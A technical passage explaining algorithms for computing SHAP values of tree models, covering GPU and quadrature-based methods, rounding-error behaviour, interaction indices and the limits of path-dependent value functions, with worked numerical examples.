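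GPUTreeShap therefore splits the tree into separate paths before the calculation starts. It merges repeated tests on one feature into a single interval, so it doesn't need to call UNWIND for them during the descent. The order of the features doesn't affect the weights, so the program can sort each path by feature and combine neighbouring entries for the same feature. Storing the paths separately takes more memory, up to $O(TDL)$ instead of $O(TL)$, because each path keeps its own copy of the tests it shares with other paths.

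A small group of threads then processes each combination of a path and a row, with one thread per entry. Each thread holds one weight. For EXTEND, it needs only its own weight and that of the thread to its left, as the recurrence for $w'_k$ shows. Threads in the same warp can read each other's values very quickly. After the last extension, each thread removes its own feature with UNWIND and adds the result to that feature's Shapley value. A path with $d$ features still needs about $d^2$ operations in total, but the threads share them, so the elapsed time grows only in proportion to $d$.

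GPUTreeShap must fit each path into one warp, so a tree's depth cannot exceed 32. Mitchell and colleagues considered this reasonable because, in their experience, high-performing boosted trees almost always have a depth of at most 16. But trees can become much deeper if the learner limits the number of leaves instead of the depth. Wettenstein and colleagues trained such a model on images of clothing, with at most 512 leaves per tree. Its deepest path had 52 tests, so GPUTreeShap couldn't run it.

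Most paths are much shorter than 32, the number of threads in a warp, so giving each path its own warp would leave most threads idle. The program instead packs several paths into each warp. Choosing which paths to put together is a version of the bin-packing problem. For the largest model, with 8,000 trees and 6.6 million leaves, packing raised the share of active threads from 30% to 95%. Finding the arrangement took 1.7 seconds and is necessary only once per model.

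Mitchell and colleagues compared one Nvidia V100 GPU with XGBoost's TreeSHAP code on 40 processor cores. For 10,000 rows, the GPU was 13 to 19 times faster on medium-sized and large models. The largest model took 51 seconds on the GPU and 930 on the cores. The GPU gave little or no speedup on small models, because startup took too much of the time. For a medium-sized model of California house prices, the 40 cores were faster when there were fewer than about 180 rows.

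The gains were larger for interaction values. Two features interact at a leaf only if its path tests both, so GPUTreeShap fixes only the features on the path, which reduces the running time from $O(TLD^2M)$ to $O(TLD^3)$. For a large model with 784 pixels as features, the time for 200 rows fell from six hours to about one minute. Some of this improvement came from the algorithm rather than the hardware, and Mitchell and colleagues noted that a CPU program might be able to use it too.

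XGBoost used TreeSHAP on CPUs until 2026, when Wettenstein and colleagues replaced it with Quadrature-TreeSHAP. The announcement of version 3.3.0 cites the new method (XGBoost, 2026).

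## Polynomials, integrals and rounding error

TreeSHAP takes $O(LD^2)$ time per tree because it repeats an $O(D)$ calculation for every feature at every leaf. Newer algorithms need only $O(LD)$ time because they add leaves together before calculating Shapley values. Linear TreeSHAP, which Yu and colleagues published in 2022, does this by representing each leaf's contribution as a polynomial, but on deep trees rounding errors can make its results useless. Several algorithms from 2026 represent the same contribution as an integral, and are at least as fast and far more accurate.

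### One polynomial per leaf

To find a feature's Shapley value at a leaf, we need one total for each coalition size: the sum of the multiplier products over all coalitions of that size. Multiplying out brackets produces these totals. For age at leaf B, the other features on the path are income, with a multiplier of 4/3, and smoking, with a multiplier of 3/2. If each of them gets a factor $(q+y)$ and the leaf's empty contribution of 18 goes in front, the product is

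$$18\left(\tfrac43+y\right)\left(\tfrac32+y\right)=36+51y+18y^2$$

Each term in the expansion takes one factor from every bracket, $q$ if the feature is known and $y$ if it is unknown. The coefficient 36 therefore belongs to the coalition of both features, 51 to the two one-feature coalitions together, and 18 to the empty coalition.

Yu and colleagues define the *summary polynomial* of a leaf with all the features on its path:

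$$G_\ell(y)=r_\ell\prod_{j\in F_\ell}(q_{j,\ell}+y)$$

Dividing it by $(q_{i,\ell}+y)$ removes feature $i$. The Shapley weights come in through a function $\psi$. For a polynomial of degree $n$ with coefficients $a_0,\dots,a_n$,

$$\psi=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{a_k}{\binom nk}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi_{i,\ell}=(q_{i,\ell}-1)\,\psi\!\left(\frac{G_\ell(y)}{q_{i,\ell}+y}\right)$$

There are $\binom nk$ coalitions with $k$ unknown features, so dividing $a_k$ by this number gives the average over these coalitions. The function $\psi$ then averages the results over the $n+1$ values of $k$. For age at leaf B, $\psi=(36+51/2+18)/3=26.5$, and multiplying by $2.5-1$ gives 39.75, as before.

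### Merging leaves on the way up

For polynomials of the same degree, $\psi$ of a sum is the sum of the $\psi$ values. Leaves B and E have the same age multiplier, 1.5, so we can add their polynomials before applying $\psi$. With age removed, leaf E's polynomial is $8y+6y^2$, and adding it to leaf B's gives $36+59y+24y^2$. The $\psi$ of this sum is 29.83, so the two leaves together contribute $1.5\times 29.83=44.75$ to age. This equals the sum of their separate contributions, 39.75 and 5.

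Leaf C is harder to include because its path tests only two features. Its polynomial has degree 2, while those of leaves B and E have degree 3. Yu and colleagues solve this with an identity: multiplying a polynomial by $(1+y)$ doesn't change its $\psi$. For example,

$$(36+51y+18y^2)(1+y)=36+87y+69y^2+18y^3$$

and $\psi=(36+87/3+69/3+18)/4=26.5$ again. The identity holds because $(1+y)$ is the factor of a feature with a multiplier of 1, which is a null player, and adding a null player to a game leaves the other Shapley values unchanged. At node 3, the algorithm can therefore multiply leaf C's polynomial by $(1+y)$ and add it to those of B and E.

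Repeated tests on a feature cause another difficulty. The four leaves below node 2 have three different age multipliers: 5/3 for leaf A, 2.5 for B and E, and 0 for C. Linear TreeSHAP deals with this by correcting earlier amounts. Let $q_e$ be the feature's multiplier after branch $e$, and $q_{e'}$ its multiplier after the previous test on the same feature, or 1 if there was none. If $G_e$ is the merged polynomial of all the leaves below the branch, the algorithm adds

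$$(q_e-1)\,\psi\!\left(\frac{G_e}{q_e+y}\right)-(q_{e'}-1)\,\psi\!\left(\frac{G_e}{q_{e'}+y}\right)$$

to the feature's Shapley value. On the branch from the root to node 2, it credits age as if all four leaves had the multiplier 5/3. On the branch to node 4, it takes back that amount for leaves B and E and adds the amount for 2.5. On the branch to leaf C, it does the same with 0. Only the amount for the last age test on each path remains. Dividing by $\tfrac53+y$ leaves a remainder for leaves B, C and E, because their polynomials don't contain this factor. The algorithm drops the remainder, which is harmless because the same quotient appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

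The algorithm now applies $\psi$ at most twice per branch, and a tree with $L$ leaves has $2L-2$ branches. TreeSHAP can need $LD$ such calculations.

### Values at fixed points

Multiplying two polynomials of degree $D$ stored as coefficients takes $O(D\log D)$ time even with a fast Fourier transform. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues store each polynomial as its values at $D+1$ fixed points. Addition, multiplication and division then work separately at each point and take $O(D)$ time. The function $\psi$ becomes a weighted sum of the stored values, with weights the program calculates in advance.

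With the points 1, 2 and 3, for instance, the polynomial $36+51y+18y^2$ has the values 105, 210 and 351. For any polynomial of degree 2, the weights at these points are 3/4, −2/3 and 1/4, so

$$\psi=\tfrac34\cdot 105-\tfrac23\cdot 210+\tfrac14\cdot 351=78.75-140+87.75=26.5$$

The algorithm takes $O(LD)$ time per tree and row. It uses $O(D^2+M)$ memory, the same as TreeSHAP. Yu and colleagues timed it on one processor core with trees of depth 2 to 18, trained on two datasets. It was faster than TreeSHAP and both versions of Fast TreeSHAP at every depth. Their experiments compared only speed. The accuracy problem comes from subtraction, as in the calculation above, where the weighted sum is $166.5 - 140 = 26.5$.

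### The integral form

A second way to write the Shapley value avoids coefficients altogether. Suppose that each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. All orders of arrival are then equally likely. If age arrives at time $p$, each other feature has already arrived with probability $p$. The Shapley value of age is therefore its expected contribution when every other feature is known independently with probability $p$, averaged over all $p$ from 0 to 1. Guillermo Owen published this result in 1972. It agrees with the subset formula because

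$$\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{M-s-1}\,dp=\frac{s!\,(M-s-1)!}{M!}$$

The left side is the probability, averaged over $p$, that the features in a given coalition of size $s$ have arrived and the rest have not. The right side is the Shapley weight.

For a single leaf, the expected contribution is easy to calculate. Feature $j$ multiplies the leaf's weight by $q_j$ with probability $p$ and by 1 otherwise, so its average factor is $1+(q_j-1)p$. Because the features arrive independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

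$$\phi_{i,\ell}=(q_{i,\ell}-1)\,r_\ell\int_0^1\prod_{j\in F_\ell\setminus\{i\}}\bigl(1+(q_{j,\ell}-1)\,p\bigr)\,dp$$

For age at leaf B, this is

$$27\int_0^1\left(1+\tfrac p3\right)\left(1+\tfrac p2\right)dp=27\left(1+\tfrac{5}{12}+\tfrac{1}{18}\right)=39.75$$

Adding up all five leaves of the example tree gives one polynomial in $p$ for each feature:

| Feature | Expected contribution | p = 0 | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | Average over p |
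|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | $28+12.5p+1.5p^2$ | 28 | 34.625 | 42 | 34.75 |
| Income | $7+9p+1.5p^2$ | 7 | 11.875 | 17.5 | 12 |
| Smoking | $3+5.5p+1.5p^2$ | 3 | 6.125 | 10 | 6.25 |

At $p=0$ the feature arrives first, and at $p=1$ it arrives last. The column for $p=1/2$ contains the Banzhaf values, because including each feature with probability 1/2 makes all coalitions equally likely. Other fixed values of $p$ give *weighted Banzhaf values*, so the Shapley value is an average of weighted Banzhaf values.

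### Gauss-Legendre quadrature

Gauss-Legendre quadrature evaluates the integrand at a few points and takes a weighted sum, so we can find the integral without multiplying out the polynomial and having to compute its coefficients again. With $n$ points, it is exact for every polynomial of degree up to $2n-1$.

To see why, let $P$ be the Legendre polynomial of degree $n$ on the interval from 0 to 1. Its zeros are the $n$ points, and its product with any polynomial of lower degree integrates to zero. Dividing the integrand $f$ by $P$ gives $f=PQ+R$, where $Q$ and $R$ have degree at most $n-1$. The integral of $PQ$ is zero, and so is its weighted sum, because $P$ is zero at each of the $n$ points. The integral and weighted sum of $f$ therefore equal those of $R$. The values of $R$ at the $n$ points determine it, and the weights integrate any polynomial of degree at most $n-1$ exactly.

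On a path with $d$ distinct features, the integrand has one factor for each of the other $d-1$ features, so its degree is at most $d-1$. The rule is therefore exact with $\lceil d/2\rceil$ points. Recovering the polynomial's coefficients would take $d$ points.

The path to leaf B has three features and needs two points. The two-point rule uses $p=0.2113$ and $p=0.7887$, each with a weight of 1/2. The algorithm moves down the tree with one number per point and multiplies each by $1+(q-1)p$ whenever the path tests a new feature:

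| Step | Value at p = 0.2113 | Value at p = 0.7887 |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the root | 1 | 1 |
| Age, q = 5/3 | 1.141 | 1.526 |
| Income, q = 4/3 | 1.221 | 1.927 |
| Age again, q = 2.5 | 1.410 | 2.757 |
| Smoking, q = 1.5 | 1.559 | 3.844 |
| Multiply by 18 | 28.057 | 69.193 |
| Divide out age, multiply by 1.5 | 31.956 | 47.544 |

The average of 31.956 and 47.544 is 39.75. At the second age test, the algorithm divides by the old age factor and multiplies by the new one. This division is safe because the points lie strictly between 0 and 1, so $1+(q-1)p$ is positive even if $q$ is 0.

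On the way back up, the algorithm adds the numbers from different leaves point by point and corrects for repeated features as Linear TreeSHAP does. It doesn't need to match degrees, because a null player's factor is always 1. With $n$ points, the running time is $O(Ln)$ per tree, which is $O(LD)$ if the rule is exact.

One-point Gauss-Legendre quadrature evaluates the integrand at $p=1/2$, so it returns the Banzhaf value. This equals the Shapley value for paths with one or two distinct features, so the two values are the same at leaves A, C and D. The difference between the totals of 52.625 and 53 comes entirely from leaves B and E.

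Li and colleagues were the first to apply this rule to trees, in their algorithm TreeGrad-Shap (February 2026). They interpret the expected contribution at $p$ as a gradient. If each feature has its own probability of being known, the expected prediction is a smooth function of these probabilities, and the contribution of feature $i$ is the slope with respect to that feature's probability. Weighting some values of $p$ more than others gives the *Beta Shapley values*, which their program also computes.

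Quadrature-TreeSHAP (May 2026) starts from weighted Banzhaf values instead, but Wettenstein and colleagues point out that its calculation for single features is algebraically the same. Mohammadi and colleagues developed QuadraSHAP for product games in general, and they say its version for trees evaluates the same polynomials at the same points as the other two methods.

### Where rounding errors grow

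A double-precision number holds about 16 significant digits, and a single-precision number holds about 7. Each operation can add an error in the last digit. These errors matter little until the program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, when the leading digits cancel and the errors become a much larger share of the result.

TreeSHAP subtracts in UNWIND, the procedure that removes a feature from the weights. To get the weight for coalition size $k$, UNWIND multiplies the weight for size $k+1$ by $z(d-k-1)/(k+1)$ and subtracts the result, where $z$ is the removed feature's zero fraction. An error in the weight for size $m$ passes through $m$ such steps before it reaches size 0. By then, it has grown by a factor of

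$$z^m\binom{d-1}{m}$$

This factor is at most 126 with 10 features on the path, but with 33 features it can reach 600 million if $z$ is close to 1. UNWIND avoids these subtractions only for features on which the instance fails. Wettenstein and colleagues similarly explain TreeSHAP's instability by noting that the Shapley value is an alternating sum of coefficients that grow like binomial coefficients.

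Linear TreeSHAP has the same kind of problem when it applies $\psi$. It calculates the weights for the stored values by inverting a *Vandermonde matrix*, which contains the powers of the fixed points. The matrix's condition number shows how much a relative error can grow in this step. According to Li and colleagues, it exceeds 100,000 for trees of depth 20, even though Yu and colleagues chose Chebyshev points, which are nearly the most stable choice. For any real points, the condition number grows exponentially with the depth.

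Li and colleagues found that the published code for Linear TreeSHAP limits these errors by departing from the paper's $O(LD)$ procedure. The code uses only as many points as each polynomial requires, so it has to prepare a separate matrix for every degree, which takes an additional $O(D^3)$ time.

Several other attempts also failed on deep trees:

- Karczmarz and colleagues had an $O(LD)$ algorithm of their own for Shapley values. It needs no Vandermonde matrix, but it removes features from a list of weights much as UNWIND does. Its errors also grow exponentially with depth, and Karczmarz and colleagues recommended Banzhaf values partly because they are more stable to compute.
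- The first version of Linear TreeSHAP stored the coefficients of the polynomial in $p$, such as 28, 12.5 and 1.5 for age. Integrating them is simple: $28+12.5/2+1.5/3=34.75$. The errors still grew, probably because the algorithm repeatedly divides features out of the coefficients.
- Li and colleagues tried complex numbers spaced evenly around the unit circle, for which the matrix has the ideal condition number of 1. The error was still about $10^{-8}$ with 35 points and about 10 with 65. They attribute this to numbers too small for the computer to represent.

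Quadrature never recovers coefficients. All its factors and weights are positive, so a product of many factors stays accurate to nearly all its digits. Some subtractions remain, for example between leaves B and E when we calculate smoking's value, but they are part of the Shapley value itself and don't involve huge intermediate numbers.

### Measured errors

Li and colleagues compared the algorithms' results with the true Shapley values. They trained trees of increasing depth on a dataset with only 11 features, so they could calculate the true values from all 2,048 coalitions. Linear TreeSHAP's error, averaged over five instances, was up to $10^{15}$ times larger than TreeGrad-Shap's. The comparison covers only one dataset, and the ratio depends on how tiny TreeGrad-Shap's error is. But it checks the individual values, which is impossible for models with many features.

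For larger models, researchers usually check efficiency instead, by adding the Shapley values to the average prediction and comparing the total with the model's prediction. A large difference shows that the values are wrong. Errors in different features can cancel, though, so passing this test is weaker evidence than matching the true values.

Mohammadi and colleagues ran this test on five random forests that classify short texts and film reviews using 5,000 word features. Four of the forests have trees up to 100 levels deep, and the fifth has trees up to 20 levels deep. The table gives the worst violations for the four deeper forests. It also gives the time per prediction for the fifth forest and for one of the four, which recognises emotions.

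| Method | Worst violation at depth 100 | Time, depth 100 | Time, depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | about $10^{9}$ | 341 ms | 27.4 ms |
| Fast TreeSHAP, version 1 | about $10^{9}$ | 326 ms | 18.4 ms |
| Linear TreeSHAP | $10^{186}$ to $10^{271}$ | 43.2 ms | 6.8 ms |
| shapiq | about $10^{30}$ | 1,650 ms | 2,205 ms |
| QuadraSHAP | at most $10^{-13}$ | 11.3 ms | 3.8 ms |

These forests predict probabilities, so a violation of $10^9$ means the values are meaningless. TreeSHAP was still accurate in the forest with a maximum depth of 20. Linear TreeSHAP fails earlier. On synthetic data with 10 features, its violation rose from $6\times10^{-14}$ for forests with 10 leaves to about 10 for forests with 10,000 leaves.

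To find the depth at which TreeSHAP becomes inaccurate in XGBoost, Wettenstein and colleagues trained models of increasing maximum depth on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images with 784 pixels as features. TreeSHAP's efficiency violation became large beyond depth 32, while quadrature remained accurate. Most boosted models are much shallower. Random forests are more at risk because scikit-learn doesn't limit their depth by default.

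### Why eight points are usually enough

The number of points needed for exact integration depends on the model. The deepest Fashion-MNIST model has paths with up to 48 distinct features, so it needs 24 points. Quadrature-TreeSHAP always uses eight, which is exact only for paths with up to 16 distinct features. In the experiments of Wettenstein and colleagues, six points already gave acceptable accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, and more than eight brought no visible improvement. XGBoost returns single-precision results, so errors far below $10^{-7}$ would not show in its output.

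They also compared the eight-point results on nine of their models with those from TreeGrad-Shap, which was exact and used up to 26 points. The largest difference in any Shapley value was $1.86\times10^{-11}$. This comparison is stronger evidence than the efficiency test because it checks each value separately.

The eight-point rule can be less accurate in principle. Suppose an instance fails on all 48 features of a path. The first feature added removes the leaf's empty contribution, so each feature should receive exactly 1/48 of the loss. The integrand for each feature is $(1-p)^{47}$, and the rule's result is 1.9% too small. Such a leaf would normally contain only a tiny share of the training rows, so this error would hardly affect the total.

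The integrand is usually smoother than its degree suggests. Every leaf contains at least one training row, so if the rows have equal weight, the multipliers of the features that the instance passes have a product of at most the number of rows. With 60,000 rows and 48 passed features, the typical multiplier is at most about 1.26, since $1.26^{48}$ is roughly 60,000. Most factors $1+(q-1)p$ then change only slightly between $p=0$ and $p=1$.

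QuadraSHAP lets the user set a tolerance for the integration error. Before the calculation, it uses the multipliers to compute an upper limit on this error and selects enough points to meet the tolerance. The limit falls geometrically as the number of points increases. Choosing the tolerance matters less for trees than for models in which every feature belongs to one long product. Mohammadi and colleagues explained predictions of a Cox survival model with 396,065 features. Exact integration took 198,033 points and 311 seconds per patient on a GPU. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, 41 to 53 points were enough, and the calculation took 0.36 seconds. The error limit doesn't cover rounding errors, which depend on the number format.

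### Speed in XGBoost

Wettenstein and colleagues compared Quadrature-TreeSHAP with XGBoost's earlier TreeSHAP code on 12 models from four datasets. Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.06 to 10.59 times faster on ordinary processors, with a median of 3.84. The table shows the times for explaining 1,000 rows with six of the models.

| Model | Longest path | Most distinct features | TreeSHAP | Quadrature-TreeSHAP | Speedup |
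|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, small | 6 | 5 | 0.003 s | 0.003 s | 1.06 |
| California housing, large | 16 | 8 | 29.0 s | 7.7 s | 3.78 |
| Adult, small | 6 | 6 | 0.004 s | 0.002 s | 2.26 |
| Adult, large | 16 | 14 | 7.8 s | 1.3 s | 6.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, large | 16 | 16 | 51.8 s | 5.6 s | 9.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, at most 512 leaves per tree | 52 | 48 | 8.3 s | 0.8 s | 10.59 |

The gain tends to grow with the number of distinct features on a path, because TreeSHAP needs more weights for longer paths and Quadrature-TreeSHAP always uses eight numbers. With a fixed number of points, the running time per tree is proportional to the number of leaves. A fixed number also suits modern processors, which can apply one instruction to several numbers at once, and the XGBoost code handles four points at a time.

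On a GPU, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.84 to 6.95 times faster than GPUTreeShap, and it also handled the Fashion-MNIST model that is too deep for GPUTreeShap. It doesn't need to pack paths of different lengths together, since every path requires the same eight evaluations.

Some of the measured speed differences between the new algorithms come from programming rather than mathematics. In Python, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 2.15 to 2.67 times faster than TreeGrad-Shap. The advantage was about the same whether TreeGrad-Shap used 3 points or 26, so the number of points can't explain it. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote GPU code for trees that was faster than XGBoost's in 17 of 18 tests, by a factor of 5.46 on average. In these tests, which explained at most 64 rows at a time, XGBoost rebuilt its representation of the trees and sent it to the GPU for every request, while their program kept its own there.

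XGBoost implemented the new method on the CPU first and on the GPU later. In May 2026, Wettenstein and colleagues reported that the GPU version was still in progress, and by September Mohammadi and colleagues had confirmed that version 3.4.1 used quadrature on the GPU as well. The Python package SHAP passes path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models to XGBoost, so its users get the new method by updating XGBoost.

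XGBoost's results are still less precise than double-precision ones. In the GPU tests, its Shapley values differed from QuadraSHAP's by up to $1.8\times10^{-6}$, and GPUTreeShap's values differed from QuadraSHAP's by up to $7.3\times10^{-6}$. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute these differences to single-precision numbers.

### Interactions between features

The integral also simplifies the interaction values that TreeSHAP finds by running twice for each feature, once with the feature fixed as known and once as unknown. For a coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, knowing one of the two features changes the contribution of the other by

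$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

The *Shapley interaction index* averages this change over all such coalitions:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

These are the Shapley weights for a game with $M-1$ players, which is what remains when $j$ is fixed. The difference between TreeSHAP's two runs is therefore $I_{ij}$, and the SHAP interaction value is half of it. For the example tree, the result is:

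| | Age | Income | Smoking | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 27.75 | 4.375 | 2.625 | 34.75 |
| Income | 4.375 | 6.75 | 0.875 | 12 |
| Smoking | 2.625 | 0.875 | 2.75 | 6.25 |

The diagonal contains the main effects. Each row sums to its feature's Shapley value, so the whole table sums to 53. All the interactions are positive because a young person's high income and non-smoking status count for more once the age is known.

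For a leaf, the integral form gives the interaction of any set $U$ of features on the path, without running the algorithm twice:

$$I_{U,\ell}=r_\ell\prod_{i\in U}(q_{i,\ell}-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\in F_\ell\setminus U}\bigl(1+(q_{j,\ell}-1)\,p\bigr)\,dp$$

A leaf contributes nothing unless its path tests every feature in $U$. For age and smoking, only leaves B and E contribute. Leaf B contributes $18\times1.5\times0.5\times\tfrac76=15.75$, where $\tfrac76$ is the integral of $1+p/3$ for income. Leaf E contributes $6\times1.5\times(-1)\times\tfrac76=-10.5$. The total is 5.25, and half of that is the 2.625 in the table.

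The three-way interaction of age, income and smoking needs no integral, since no other features remain. Leaf B contributes 4.5 and leaf E contributes −3, for a total of 1.5. This is how much the interaction between any two of the features increases when the third becomes known. Unlike the entries in the table, indices of different orders don't add up to 53, because the Shapley values alone already do.

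Each feature in $U$ moves one factor out of the integral, which lowers the integrand's degree by 1. So $\lceil(d-s+1)/2\rceil$ points are enough for sets of $s$ features, and interactions never need more points than Shapley values.

Muschalik and colleagues had already extended Linear TreeSHAP to interactions of any order with TreeSHAP-IQ, which divides the summary polynomial by the factors of all the features in the interaction. For sets of $s$ features, it takes $O\bigl(TLD\binom{M-1}{s-1}\bigr)$ time per row, where $M$ is the number of features in the dataset. Quadrature-TreeSHAP considers only sets of features that occur together on a path. With a fixed number of quadrature points, it takes $O(TLd^{s-1})$ time, where $d$ is the largest number of distinct features on any path. For three-way interactions in a dataset with 54 features, the binomial coefficient is 1,378, while $d^2$ is 324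 for a model with $d = 18$.

Wettenstein and colleagues timed Python versions of Quadrature-TreeSHAP and TreeSHAP-IQ explaining a single row of a forest-cover dataset with 54 features. Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 12 times faster for pairs of features and 1,209 times faster for sets of six. On the largest model they could compare, it computed three-way interactions in 1.4 seconds, while TreeSHAP-IQ took 30 seconds.

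In XGBoost, which computes only pairs of features, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 3.8 to 58 times faster than TreeSHAP on ordinary processors, with a median of 12.9. The gains were smallest for California housing, which has only eight features, because TreeSHAP repeats its calculation for every feature in the dataset. On a GPU, GPUTreeShap, which is also limited to features on the same path, was faster than Quadrature-TreeSHAP on three of the 11 models that both could handle.

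## What the path proportions condition on

TreeSHAP and its successors return exact Shapley values of the path-dependent value function, which can differ from the conditional expectation described in the 2018 paper. Lundberg and colleagues defined $v(S)$ as $E[f(x)\mid x_S]$, the expected prediction given the known features, and presented EXPVALUE as a way to estimate it. Their description of the weight that reaches a leaf, as the share of matching training rows that fall into it, is correct for some datasets but not in general. A row matches if it agrees with the instance on every known feature.

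### A counterexample with six rows

Users had already pointed out the problem on GitHub when Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, published a small counterexample. It has two binary features and six training rows:

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The tree tests $X_1$ at the root and $X_2$ at both nodes below, so each combination of values has its own leaf. Let $F(a,b)$ be the prediction for $X_1=a$ and $X_2=b$, and suppose we know only that $X_2=0$. Three training rows have $X_2=0$. Two of them have $X_1=0$ and one has $X_1=1$, so the average prediction over the matching rows is

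$$E[F\mid X_2=0]=\tfrac23F(0,0)+\tfrac13F(1,0)$$

The recursion begins at the root, where $X_1$ is unknown. Three of the six rows went each way, so each branch gets half the weight. On both sides, the recursion then follows the branch for $X_2=0$:

$$v(X_2)=\tfrac12F(0,0)+\tfrac12F(1,0)$$

If $F(0,0)=0$ and $F(1,0)=90$, the conditional expectation is 30, while the recursion gives 45. The two features usually have the same value in this dataset, so $X_1=0$ is more likely when $X_2=0$. The recursion does not account for this because it divides the weight at the root without using the value of $X_2$.

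### What a path proportion leaves out

Let $A_1,\dots,A_K$ be the events that a row takes the right branch at each of the $K$ tests on the way to a leaf. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, use the chain rule of probability to write the correct weight of the leaf:

$$P(\text{leaf}\mid x_S)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(A_k\mid A_1,\dots,A_{k-1},\,x_S)$$

At a test on a known feature, the recursion correctly uses a factor of 1 if the instance passes and 0 if it fails. At a test on an unknown feature, it uses the path proportion $P(A_k\mid A_1,\dots,A_{k-1})$, which does not condition on $x_S$. The recursion therefore assumes that, among the rows at a node, the branch a row takes is independent of the values of the known features.

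Amoukou and colleagues state essentially the same factorisation and call it a Markov property along the path. Their printed formula includes only some of the earlier tests in each condition, but their worked example uses node covers, which reflect all of them.

The covers reflect all the earlier tests, so a known feature affects the proportions below its own test but not those above it. If we know that $X_1=1$ in the six-row dataset, the recursion moves to the right-hand node, where two of the three rows have $X_2=1$, so the weights of 1/3 and 2/3 are correct.

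Even below the test on a known feature, the proportions depend only on the branch taken, not on the feature's exact value. When only the age of the 30-year-old in the example tree is known, the recursion sends 15/60 of the weight to leaf A, because 15 of the 60 people aged up to 50 have incomes of at most 30. The share among 30-year-olds could be much higher or lower.

The tree doesn't contain the information needed to correct these weights. For a non-smoker, the recursion gives $v(\text{smoking})=40$. The covers show that node 4 received 20 non-smokers and 10 smokers, but not how many of the other 70 people smoke. If all 70 smoke, the average prediction for non-smokers is 90. If the people at leaves A and D are non-smokers and those at leaf C are smokers, the average is 33.3. The tree and its covers are identical in both cases, so no algorithm that reads only the tree can recover the conditional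 expectation.

### Independent features

If the features are independent, the missing condition makes no difference. The probability of passing a test on age then depends only on the earlier age tests on the path, whatever we know about income or smoking. Multiplying the factors for each unknown feature gives the probability that its value lies in the leaf's range:

$$P(\text{leaf}\mid x_S)=\prod_{j\in S}\mathbf 1[x_j\text{ in range}]\;\prod_{j\notin S}P(X_j\text{ in range})$$

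The order of the tests doesn't appear in this formula, so two trees that make the same predictions have the same $v(S)$. The fever-and-cough example in the 2018 paper is such a case because its two symptoms are independent. The difference would have been visible if the symptoms were dependent.

The recursion matches the conditional expectation only if the features are independent among the training rows as the library weights them. The Hessian weights in an XGBoost classifier usually depend on several features together, so features that are independent in the unweighted data can become dependent after weighting.

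Small samples are another source of error. In simulations with uncorrelated features, Liu and colleagues found that path-dependent values were close to the values for the whole population, but less accurate than values computed by averaging over all the rows. They attribute the lower accuracy to the small number of rows at the lower nodes. In the example tree, the proportions for smoking come from only the 30 people at node 4, although all 100 training rows record whether the person smokes.

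### Two trees with the same predictions

When features are dependent, the order of the tests affects the Shapley values. Suppose a model predicts 1 if both features in the six-row dataset equal 1, and 0 otherwise. A tree can represent this model by testing either feature first. The table gives the values for the instance (1,1):

| Value function | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(X_1)$ | $v(X_2)$ | $v(\text{both})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
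|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion, $X_1$ tested first | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| Recursion, $X_2$ tested first | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| Conditional expectation | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In each tree, the recursion gives the correct conditional expectation of 2/3 for the feature at the root, because knowing that this feature is 1 leads to a node where the other feature is 1 in two of three rows. For the feature tested second, the recursion splits the weight equally between the root's branches and gives 1/2 instead of 2/3. The feature at the root therefore receives 5/12 and the other only 1/4, although the two features are symmetric in both the data and the model.

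This doesn't contradict the symmetry property of the Shapley value, because $v(X_1)$ and $v(X_2)$ differ. The asymmetry comes from the value function rather than the Shapley formula.

The two possible root tests reduce the training error equally, so how the learner breaks the tie determines which feature appears more important. In a forest with equal numbers of both trees, the two effects cancel and each feature receives the correct Shapley value, 1/3. The forest's $v(X_1)$ and $v(X_2)$ are still too low, at 7/12 instead of 2/3, and the Shapley values are correct only because the two features are interchangeable.

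*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* gives an example in which the most influential feature changes too. The model predicts 2.03 if $X_2$ is negative. If $X_2$ is positive, it predicts 1 for negative $X_1$ and 2 for positive $X_1$. A tree that tests $X_2$ first needs three leaves, and one that tests $X_1$ first needs four. The data are distributed as follows:

| | $X_1$ negative | $X_1$ positive |
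|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ positive | 27% | 39% |
| $X_2$ negative | 33% | 1% |

For instances with negative $X_1$ and positive $X_2$, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1.74. The two trees divide the difference of −0.74 in opposite ways:

| Tree | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tests $X_2$ first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Tests $X_1$ first | −0.29 | −0.45 |

The first tree attributes most of the low prediction to $X_1$, and the second to $X_2$. This affects at least the 27% of the data in that region. A learner could plausibly grow either tree, because the first splits leave almost the same variance (0.160 and 0.158). This reversal can matter in lending, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors in the decision. If the prediction were a credit score, the main factor could depend on which feature the tree tested first.

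The path-dependent value function thus lacks *implementation invariance*, the property that two models with identical predictions always get identical explanations. Conditional expectations have this property because they depend only on the predictions and the data.

### More data does not remove the difference

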